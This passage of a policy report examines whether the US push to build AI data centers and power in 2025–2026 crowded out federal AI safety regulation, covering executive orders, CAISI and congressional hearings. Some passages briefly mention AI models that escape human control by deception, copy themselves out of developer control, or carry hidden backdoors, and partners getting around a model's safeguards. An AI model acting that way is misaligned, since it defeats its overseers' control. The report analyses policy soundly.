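# Infrastructure-first AI policy in the United States and its effect on safety regulation

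## What is infrastructure-first AI policy, and what did it follow?

Infrastructure-first AI policy is based on the view that leading in AI depends mainly on building enough data centers, chip factories and power plants, quickly and on a country's own soil. On this view, the government's main job is to remove obstacles to construction. Building this infrastructure became a leading aim of US federal policy in 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which used the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!".

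Safety regulation means binding duties on AI developers, such as testing, reporting, security or approval before release, meant to reduce serious harm from their models. A government can promote AI infrastructure and regulate safety at the same time. But officials and lawmakers have limited time, and the United States had few binding safety duties to begin with, so the push to build may have come at the expense of oversight.

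### Why frontier AI needs large data centers

Frontier AI models are those that match or exceed the most capable existing models. Developers train them by running vast numbers of calculations on specialized chips. The computing used to train a leading model has grown about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard cabinet from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes and ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center usually draws.

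A single AI data center can now use as much power as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the largest one operating in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Both data center figures are outside estimates based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electric-power research institute, forecast that the largest single training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, but they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

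The power also has to be firm, or available at any hour, because idle chips waste a very large investment. Developers often turn to natural gas, which is fairly cheap, runs all day and takes less time to build than most alternatives. Some start with gas turbines on the site and connect to the grid later. Developers therefore choose sites far more for their access to power than for their closeness to users. A signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about a twentieth of a second, which is a small delay when a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

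### What only government can give

A developer can buy chips and hire builders itself, but it depends on government for permitting, the set of reviews and approvals a project needs before construction may start. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for Congress, describes data centers as typically a matter for state and local siting authorities. A project on private land with an ordinary utility connection may need few federal approvals.

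Federal agencies are involved in data center projects mostly through electricity and land. The research service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that some kinds of power plant need permits from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers, and that a new gas pipeline may need FERC's approval. Building on federal land requires authorization from the agency that manages it. When an agency takes a major action of this kind, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires it to study the environmental effects. Because the requirement depends on federal action rather than the size of the building, NEPA can apply to a data center on an army base but not to a much larger private one.

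The AI companies want these approvals to go faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the government to cut overlapping NEPA reviews of the same project and to develop "categorical exclusions", which exempt classes of action from detailed study. It also asked for help connecting sites to the grid, and for loans and loan guarantees for makers of turbines and grid parts.

Some of what government offers is substantial. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) describes how the Army has offered developers leases of up to 50 years on military land, with requirements that include NEPA reviews. In June 2026, FERC opened proceedings on grid access for large users such as data centers, covering every regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located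 Load* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* reports that the department closed a $26.5 billion loan package in February 2026 to add more than 16 gigawatts of supply. Few banks could match that amount, but the money went to two utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power, so it reaches AI developers only indirectly.

The government can attach a condition to each of these benefits, meaning a duty that a company accepts in return for the lease, permit or loan. President Joe Biden tried this in January 2025, in his last days in office, with an order on AI data centers on federal land (Executive Order 14141).

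### Federal AI policy at the end of 2024

The main federal instrument on AI risk at that point was an earlier Biden order, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), singled out "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that made it much easier for non-experts to create biological or nuclear weapons, automated powerful cyberattacks, or escaped human control by deception.

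Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to. A company had to disclose:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what security guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm.

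The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about twelve days (10^6 seconds) to perform 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's guide, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took roughly five times that many operations.

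These duties required companies to report, but not to pass a test or get approval before releasing a model. The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, to write guidelines for red-team testing, but these were not binding. The cluster rule made data centers a subject of safety policy as well. In 2023 the government wanted to know where large computing clusters were because of what people might train on them.

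The AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, did the testing. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) recounts how Congress argued over what regulatory powers, if any, the institute should have, without settling the matter. The paper's publisher, the R Street Institute, is a think tank that favors light regulation, which shows in its description of the 2023 debate as "fear-based," but its chronology is useful. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed new regulators, licenses and audits for AI. Several leading bills in that Congress were milder and would have encouraged developers to be more open or to follow NIST's best practices, but none became law. A bipartisan House task force published a report in December 2024, but it was mostly general. R Street compares the deadlock to the long failure to pass a federal privacy law, where members of both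 parties wanted action but disagreed about liability and about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The states did not get far with frontier models either. California's legislature passed a bill on them in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

So the binding federal duties on frontier developers rested on a presidential order, and the next president could revoke it alone.

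### How one side of an issue can crowd out another

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. In infrastructure-first policy, the problem is a shortage of computing and power, the cause is slow approval, the moral judgment is that delay lets China take the lead, and the remedy is to build more infrastructure.

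What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the cautious program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. Frames also limit the options a debate considers. Entman wrote that American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War weighed immediate war against sanctions followed by war, and rarely considered negotiation. In a comparable debate about AI, two sides would argue loudly over gas and solar power, and neither would mention testing the models. But Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence the audience, so counting slogans in speeches is weak evidence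 of their effect by itself.

Framing is about how people see an issue, while agenda-setting is about which issues get officials' time. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of agenda-setting in 1984, after interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policy. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* explains that, in Kingdon's account, an issue reaches the agenda when a recognized problem, an available solution and favorable politics coincide, a moment called a "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone has used them, and that attention can jump to a different problem before officials have solved the first. One could describe Congress's interest in AI risk in 2023 as a policy window. But Mucciaroni's main criticism is that the theory is so broad that almost any outcome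 fits it, and that it explains when agendas change better than why. The theory can therefore describe a loss of interest in safety but cannot show that data centers were the cause.

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes a more specific mechanism. Governments, like people, can attend to only so much at once. Attention to one problem "almost always consumes precious agenda space", so a warning that would prompt action in a quiet year may go unheeded in a crowded one. In the book's example, the public health system may decay without policymakers noticing while they work on the fairness of taxes. Attention is most limited when a decision is near. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) describes the "serial shift", in which Congress has to move from handling many issues at once to dealing with one.

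This may not always happen. Congress has many committees and the executive branch has many agencies, so they can work on different problems at the same time. Attention to one aspect of a technology can even lead people to notice others. Jones and Baumgartner describe how Americans associated nuclear power with progress in the 1950s but by the 1960s had come to associate it with environmental danger, unsafe work and the spread of weapons. Both facts and opponents' arguments contributed to this change.

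Surveys of the public have found little evidence that concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. One measure of that concern fell in the second experiment, but the third did not reproduce the drop. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports little decline in concern about climate change among 1,858 British residents questioned before and during the pandemic. Both results suggest that crowding out is not automatic, but they carry over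 poorly to Congress, because committees have a fixed number of hearing days, while people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one.

### Three kinds of displacement

Displacement means that one policy aim pushes out another. It can happen in attention, when hearings and speeches move from one subject to the other; in instruments, when a government repeals safety rules or never passes them; and in institutions, when an agency gets a new task and does less of its old one. One kind can occur without the others. For example, Congress might stop talking about AI risk while an agency goes on testing models as before.

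| Kind | Evidence for displacement | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hearings on model risks fall as hearings on power and permitting rise, above all within the same committees | Both rise together; or interest in risks fell before interest in construction grew |
| Instruments | Officials repeal or shelve a safety duty because it slows building; or lawmakers trade one away for a permitting bill | Repeal came before the building program; or bills died over older disputes such as preemption and liability |
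| Institutions | An agency takes on construction work and loses staff, money or authority for testing | The agency keeps testing while others handle construction; or its new task has nothing to do with building |

A decline in safety regulation does not by itself show that infrastructure-first policy caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a similar causal claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It checks whether each supposed effect is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Growing investment in AI, for instance, may owe more to the success of ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. Similarly, an administration may speed up construction and drop safety rules because it dislikes regulation. In that case, safety rules would have fared no better if nobody had wanted new data centers.

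Displacement is hardest to establish for laws that never passed. Congress had no frontier safety statute to repeal at the end of 2024, so displacement there could appear only as failed bills, and most bills fail in any Congress. Jones and Baumgartner observe that it is fairly easy to get a hearing in Washington and very hard to get a policy. A failed safety bill is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless it had a real path to passage, such as a committee vote or the support of party leaders, and lost it because of the push to build infrastructure.

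## What did the White House change in 2025?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for federal reporting duties on frontier developers. The Commerce Department later renamed the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its task. On July 23, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed a separate order for the data center program. The program is unlikely to have caused the first and largest loss to safety regulation, the January revocation, because it came later, though it may have affected safety policy afterwards.

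### The repeal of the reporting duties

Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a bulk repeal, Executive Order 14148. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda, including others on vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. In its opening section, Trump justified the whole list by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" that he said had overburdened businesses with regulation, without mentioning AI or data centers. He left Biden's order on data centers (Executive Order 14141), then six days old, in force.

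Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three White House officials 180 days to write an action plan to do so. The same officials had to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's AI order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy, as far as the law allowed, granting exemptions in the meantime if this took long. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order's stated concerns were barriers to innovation and "ideological bias" in AI systems, and it did not mention power, permits or data centers.

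The White House explained the repeal in July in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), saying that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was too important to burden with bureaucracy so early. This is an objection to regulating AI at all, and it would apply even if no new data centers were planned. Officials may already have been thinking about construction in January, but nothing in the two orders suggests that this was why they dropped the reporting duties.

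### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute well, because its guidelines had always been voluntary.

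Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks. It would:

- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the Defense and Energy departments and other agencies;
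- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Testing continued, but its scope changed. Lutnick wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's order had also covered models that escape human control by deception, a risk that is missing from Lutnick's examples and is harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's skill at writing malware. CAISI would also now argue against foreign rules, which is awkward for a testing body because those rules might rest on tests like its own.

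Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. Both readings fit the statement, because MacKenzie was describing the center's work and Carvao was describing its purpose. Neither reading supports the claim that infrastructure displaced safety work, since none of the six tasks involves building anything.

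### What the Action Plan contains

The Action Plan has three parts, which the White House calls pillars. Fewer than a third of its 103 bulleted recommendations are in the infrastructure pillar.

| Pillar | Recommended actions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI Innovation | 58 | Deregulation, open models, adoption by government and industry, workers, science, interpretability, evaluation |
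| Build American AI Infrastructure | 29 | Permitting, the grid, chip factories, training of workers, secure data centers, cybersecurity, incident response |
| Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security | 16 | Exports, export controls, tests of frontier models for security risks, biosecurity |

The AI Action Plan uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" once, in its introduction, to sum up its case for vast AI infrastructure and the energy to run it. The administration said it would "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" to build this infrastructure. The slogan was therefore aimed at environmental policy and slow approvals. The White House addressed AI regulation separately in the preceding paragraph, quoting Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that onerous rules could paralyze the technology. Later in the introduction, it also promised to prevent misuse and theft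 of AI and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

Infrastructure did not dominate the plan by number of recommendations either. Only 19 concern permitting, the grid, chip factories or the training of construction and maintenance workers. Another 26, spread over nine headings in all three pillars, concern safety or security in a broad sense, including one that appears twice. Counting gives a student hackathon the same weight as opening federal land to developers, so it is a poor measure of priorities, but it does show that the plan still addressed AI risk.

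### The plan's safety recommendations

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full list in its copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The recommendations closest to the old institute's work are on testing frontier models. The White House warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to test for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. It argued that because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in American models preview what adversaries will have later. This is a fairly strong case for testing, and it follows from the same race with China that the administration used to justify building.

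A second group of items was meant to improve testing in general. NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would fund testbeds where researchers could test systems in secure, realistic settings. The White House also suggested that regulators eventually explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, but it proposed no new law.

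America's AI Action Plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes their behavior hard to predict. It recommended a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), control (keeping a system within set limits), and robustness against inputs designed to make a system fail. It gave no budget for the program. A commentary at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, called the interpretability items a start but "modest given the potential risks", and argued that faster deployment calls for faster progress in understanding models.

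The biosecurity items deal with companies that make DNA to order. A malicious customer could order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen, so the White House recommended screening orders and customers and creating a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious buyers. The plan also calls for the federal cybersecurity agency to rewrite its incident response playbooks to cover failures of AI systems, and for NIST and CAISI to work with industry so that response teams have the standards and tools to handle those failures.

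The infrastructure pillar also calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, meant for military and intelligence data, that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The plan has only one item on security for commercial developers, whose model weights are also worth stealing. Under that item, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies would work with leading companies on protection against hackers and insiders.

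Anthropic, which had asked for faster permitting, welcomed the plan's support for both infrastructure and "strengthening safety testing and security coordination". The quote comes from the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), which collects only praise and so doesn't represent overall opinion. It still shows that a company could want support for both infrastructure and safety testing.

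### Which recommendations bind anyone

None of the plan's safety items binds developers by itself. The White House described the plan as "policy recommendations", and an agency has to act before a recommendation affects anyone outside government. Even then, most of the safety items would not bind developers, because they involve agencies testing, publishing, meeting and recruiting, and companies can choose whether to take part.

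The main safety exception is biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This binding condition would apply to laboratories, not to AI developers.

The White House was willing to set ideological conditions on AI developers. It recommended that agencies buy large language models only from companies that keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a Brookings commentary, called this intervention in content "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document largely aimed at removing regulation. Agencies could also restrict AI-related funding for states with burdensome AI laws. But for subsidized chip factories, the White House recommended removing "all extraneous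 policy requirements".

Trump signed three orders to go with the plan. *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* lists their subjects as the purchase of "ideologically neutral" models, faster permitting for data centers, and AI exports. None covered model testing, interpretability or biosecurity. The Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the orders named responsible officials and deadlines, while it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the other recommendations. Agencies therefore had binding instructions on construction but not on safety. This is evidence of what the White House cared about most, but weaker evidence that infrastructure displaced safety, because exports and ideology also got orders and a fourth order on safety would not have slowed construction.

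### How Executive Order 14318 speeds up construction

The permitting order is in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It binds federal agencies and benefits companies without imposing duties on them.

The order first defines a "Data Center Project" as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, such as training models or running them for users. A hundred megawatts would supply about a thousand of Nvidia's 72-processor cabinets, not counting power for cooling. The order also covers what data centers depend on, including power lines, gas pipelines, chips and networking equipment. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as power sources, but not wind or solar, and includes any other "dispatchable baseload" source, meaning plants that can run around the clock on demand.

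A project of either kind then qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These tests exclude very little. Any data center large enough to meet the definition also passes the 100-megawatt test, so the other ways to qualify matter mainly for projects such as turbine factories and pipelines. The order gives no criteria for a secretary's designation.

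Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to buy what a plant produces. Other agencies had to report what existing funds they could add.

Federal funding can subject a project to federal environmental review, and the order tries to prevent this. It says that financial aid is not a "major Federal action", the trigger for NEPA review, if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses the aid. Agencies must presume that they lack such control when the aid is less than 50 percent of the project's total cost. For example, an agency lending $4.9 billion to a $10 billion campus would start by presuming that the loans require no review. The presumption covers only financial aid. A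 lease on federal land or a permit to fill a wetland could still lead to a review, so the order also directs agencies to identify existing categorical exclusions and establish new ones.

Projects that still need review may qualify for a faster track called FAST-41, named after a 2015 transportation law. The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, which runs it, may first list a qualifying project for "transparency" and publish its review schedule on a public dashboard. The council then helps eligible projects move up to "covered" status, under which agencies coordinate their work on a timetable, though the projects must still get their permits.

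Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permitting by revising regulations under the clean air, clean water and toxic-waste laws, and to find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials would review common construction activities once for the next ten years instead of project by project. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide water permit.

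Finally, the order opens federal land. The Interior and Energy departments would offer suitable sites, and the Defense Department would competitively lease land on military bases.

The 2025 order sets no requirements for the models that companies will train on these sites, so a developer can qualify for funding, faster permitting or federal land without testing a model, reporting a training run or protecting model weights. Officials examine a project's spending, electric load and effect on wetlands. Biden's 2023 order had treated large computing clusters as a safety matter.

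One short section of the document that made land easier to get revokes Executive Order 14141, Biden's order on AI data centers, which had attached conditions to the use of federal land. Trump gave no specific reason. This is the clearest case of displacement among the instruments of 2025, because the building program itself removed existing conditions.

### What agencies had built by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence as of August 27, 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, and worse on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies.

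Permit changes came relatively quickly. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits, which allow work in wetlands and streams under a streamlined process, and made data centers eligible, as Miranda Willson (2026) reported in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*. The faster track has produced less so far. According to the Permitting Council, the first data center on it was an expansion of a QTS campus in Richmond, Virginia, where the developer expects construction to begin by January 2028. The federal Permitting Dashboard shows that none of the project's four reviews is complete and that the last has a target date of June 2027.

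A larger project followed in Pike County, Ohio, on the Energy Department's decommissioned Portsmouth nuclear site. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes it as a "frontier training AI data center" that would have its own power supply and be the largest AI data center in the world. Two of its four reviews are complete, and officials expect the rest by January 29, 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026). The project connects the building program directly to frontier models, because a company would train them there with federal help on permits.

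In April 2025, before the Action Plan, the Energy Department identified 16 possible sites on its land, and it later selected four for the first round. In July 2026 it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for a data center that would generate 2 gigawatts of its own power, according to *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Negotiations, permits and security reviews were still to come.

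The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Paducah, Kentucky, that the investment firm Brookfield will develop with more than $100 billion of private money and is expected to complete in 2031. NextEra Energy plans to add 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The department presented the surplus power as consistent with the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise that the buildout will not raise household electricity bills, so officials did include a public aim other than speed. The announcement contains no comparable commitment about the AI models, although a press release might leave out security terms that a lease would include.

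The search for land has since widened. In September 2026 the Interior Department ordered officials to identify public lands for AI data centers, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the policy. By the cutoff date of the Wilson Center's audit, the plan had not yet produced a completed data center, any delivered power or a measurable cut in permitting times. According to the audit, this was mostly because it has become so hard to build anything large in the United States.

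### What happened to the safety recommendations

Model testing is among the better-documented parts of the plan. In its audit, the Wilson Center cites CAISI's published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. Tests of American models depend on voluntary agreements, and CAISI may keep the results private, so the public record probably understates its work. The Wilson Center also found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

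Security standards have progressed more slowly. NIST has published a first draft on threats to AI data centers, with some basic recommendations. In a memorandum, NSPM-11, the president told agencies to plan for high-security computing and to form security partnerships with companies. Neither document sets rules that private data centers must follow.

The biosecurity condition, the strictest of the plan's safety recommendations, has not been publicly implemented. A 2024 framework still requires federally funded researchers to buy from DNA suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The White House had wanted to replace this voluntary attestation. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement and no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The data center program is probably not the reason, since DNA screening does not need the same officials or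 permits.

The administration moved faster against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a process for identifying laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants, and the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to bring the cases. The administration was slow on a safety rule unrelated to data centers but quick to act against state rules, so its general view of regulation explains more of the record than competition from data center construction does.

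A security problem, rather than the plan, led to the most forceful federal action on a frontier model. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest system after the company's partners had found ways around its safeguards. The administration was also setting up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Emma Whitford and Bradley Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of such vulnerabilities had "veered from" the plan.

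There is little sign that one institution's construction work displaced another's model testing. The Energy Department, the Permitting Council, the Army Corps and the Interior Department took on the construction work, while CAISI continued testing models. A conflict is most likely at the Energy Department, which offers land for data centers and also takes part in the plan's testing work, but the audit does not report one.

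Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the plan's authors, told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that the plan's priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. His summary left out testing, which the plan had included. Trump wrote more bluntly in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, in a post that also denounced a "conspiracy" against data centers.

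## Did Congress's attention move from AI risks to data centers and power?

Members of Congress paid more attention to data centers and power from 2025 on, but there is little sign that this reduced their attention to AI risks. They were less interested in risks in early 2025 than two years before, mostly because they had turned to competition with China and to state AI laws. By September 2026 their interest in risks was strong again, while data centers were also a major political issue.

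This judgment rests on individual hearings. No one appears to have published a count of AI hearings, bills or speeches by subject that covers both the 118th Congress (2023–2024) and the 119th (2025–2026).

### What the published counts measure

The closest substitute is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI. The report counts witnesses at AI-related hearings, not the hearings themselves. It counted 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a Congress, so they are fairly comparable. By this measure, overall attention to AI fell 22 percent between those two years.

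Stanford HAI also sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects, but only for 2017 to 2025 combined, so the figures can't be used to track a shift from one Congress to the next. General AI governance has the most witnesses, with 113, followed by national security and defense with 74. Energy is the smallest subject in the House, with three. This must be an undercount, because a single House hearing on data centers and electricity in April 2025 had four witnesses. Stanford HAI either put some of them under other subjects or left them out.

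Industry's share of witnesses rose from 27 percent in the 118th Congress to 37 percent in the first year of the 119th, while academia's fell from 25 to 15 percent. A committee that hears from more companies will probably hear more about what companies need, but those needs could be looser rules as easily as more electricity.

*On the Hill in 2025*, from the nonprofit Environmental and Energy Study Institute, lists 180 hearings on climate, energy and the environment that year, 128 of them in the House. Only two of the House hearings fell under the category of AI and data centers, while the House Natural Resources Committee alone held six on wildfires.

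Two hearings is also too low a count, because AI's power demand came up at hearings with other titles. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in April 2025 that members had heard about this demand at every energy subcommittee hearing that year. In a review of March and April 2025, EESI named AI's power consumption as a major theme. But EESI does not track hearings on AI risks, so its figures cannot show whether power replaced those risks as a subject.

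Other lists are even less suited to the question:

- Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* counts by committee, not by subject. It stops at the 118th Congress and leaves out subcommittees and roundtables.
- *Hearings*, an online tracker, looks for AI in the title of a meeting or the name of a committee. It therefore includes a hearing on "court packing" at the Supreme Court, because the subcommittee in charge also handles AI.
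- American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts federal AI bills into five categories by intent. Someone could build a count from it, but members can introduce a bill at little cost, so bills are a weaker measure of attention than hearings.

A better count would start from a full list of hearings in both Congresses and sort members' questions by subject, because hearing titles don't reliably show what members discussed. It would then compare each committee with its own earlier record, because hearing days are limited.

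### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Without such a count, two Senate hearings can at least illustrate what changed. The R Street Institute built its account of a change of mood in Congress around these hearings, which were held almost exactly two years apart. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at both.

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Senators mainly wanted to know what rules to write. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for specific proposals, Altman offered three. A new agency would license work on models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out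 of its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from the chipmaker AMD, the data center company CoreWeave and Microsoft. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", and Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, had said it would look for ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Cruz asked how much harm an approval process like Europe's would do, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Altman also objected to complying with 50 different sets of state rules. He told senators that the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy, so the country needed much more energy.

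Altman had therefore reversed himself on the central point, since the license he proposed in 2023 was a form of government approval. But the questions had also changed, from Kennedy's invitation to propose rules to Cruz's invitation to criticize them. R Street suggests that Altman and other executives shifted partly because of the new tone in Washington after Trump revoked Biden's order.

Data centers are not prominent in R Street's own explanation. It lists three new features of the debate in Congress: the race with China had become the dominant concern, state AI laws had become a major point of dispute, and members were somewhat more interested in AI's benefits. Concerns about misuse persisted. On this account, members were interested in computing and power largely because they wanted to beat China, and the same goal made them wary of regulation. The push to build would then have accompanied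 the decline in interest in regulation without causing it.

The 2023 hearing was also less typical of its time than the contrast suggests. It was the first of six on "Oversight of AI". One of the six was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, which are not frontier safety issues. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied them through 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. It found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that participants cast some approaches to regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. Industry influence and appeals to national rivalry were therefore already present when Congress was supposedly most worried about AI.

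### Three House hearings on electricity

In spring 2025, House committees held three hearings on the power AI would need. Risks from AI models came up at two of them.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Did model risks come up? |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, Energy and Commerce subcommittee on energy | Todd Brickhouse, Asim Haque and Noel Black, from the power industry; Tyler Norris, Duke University | Not among the main themes |
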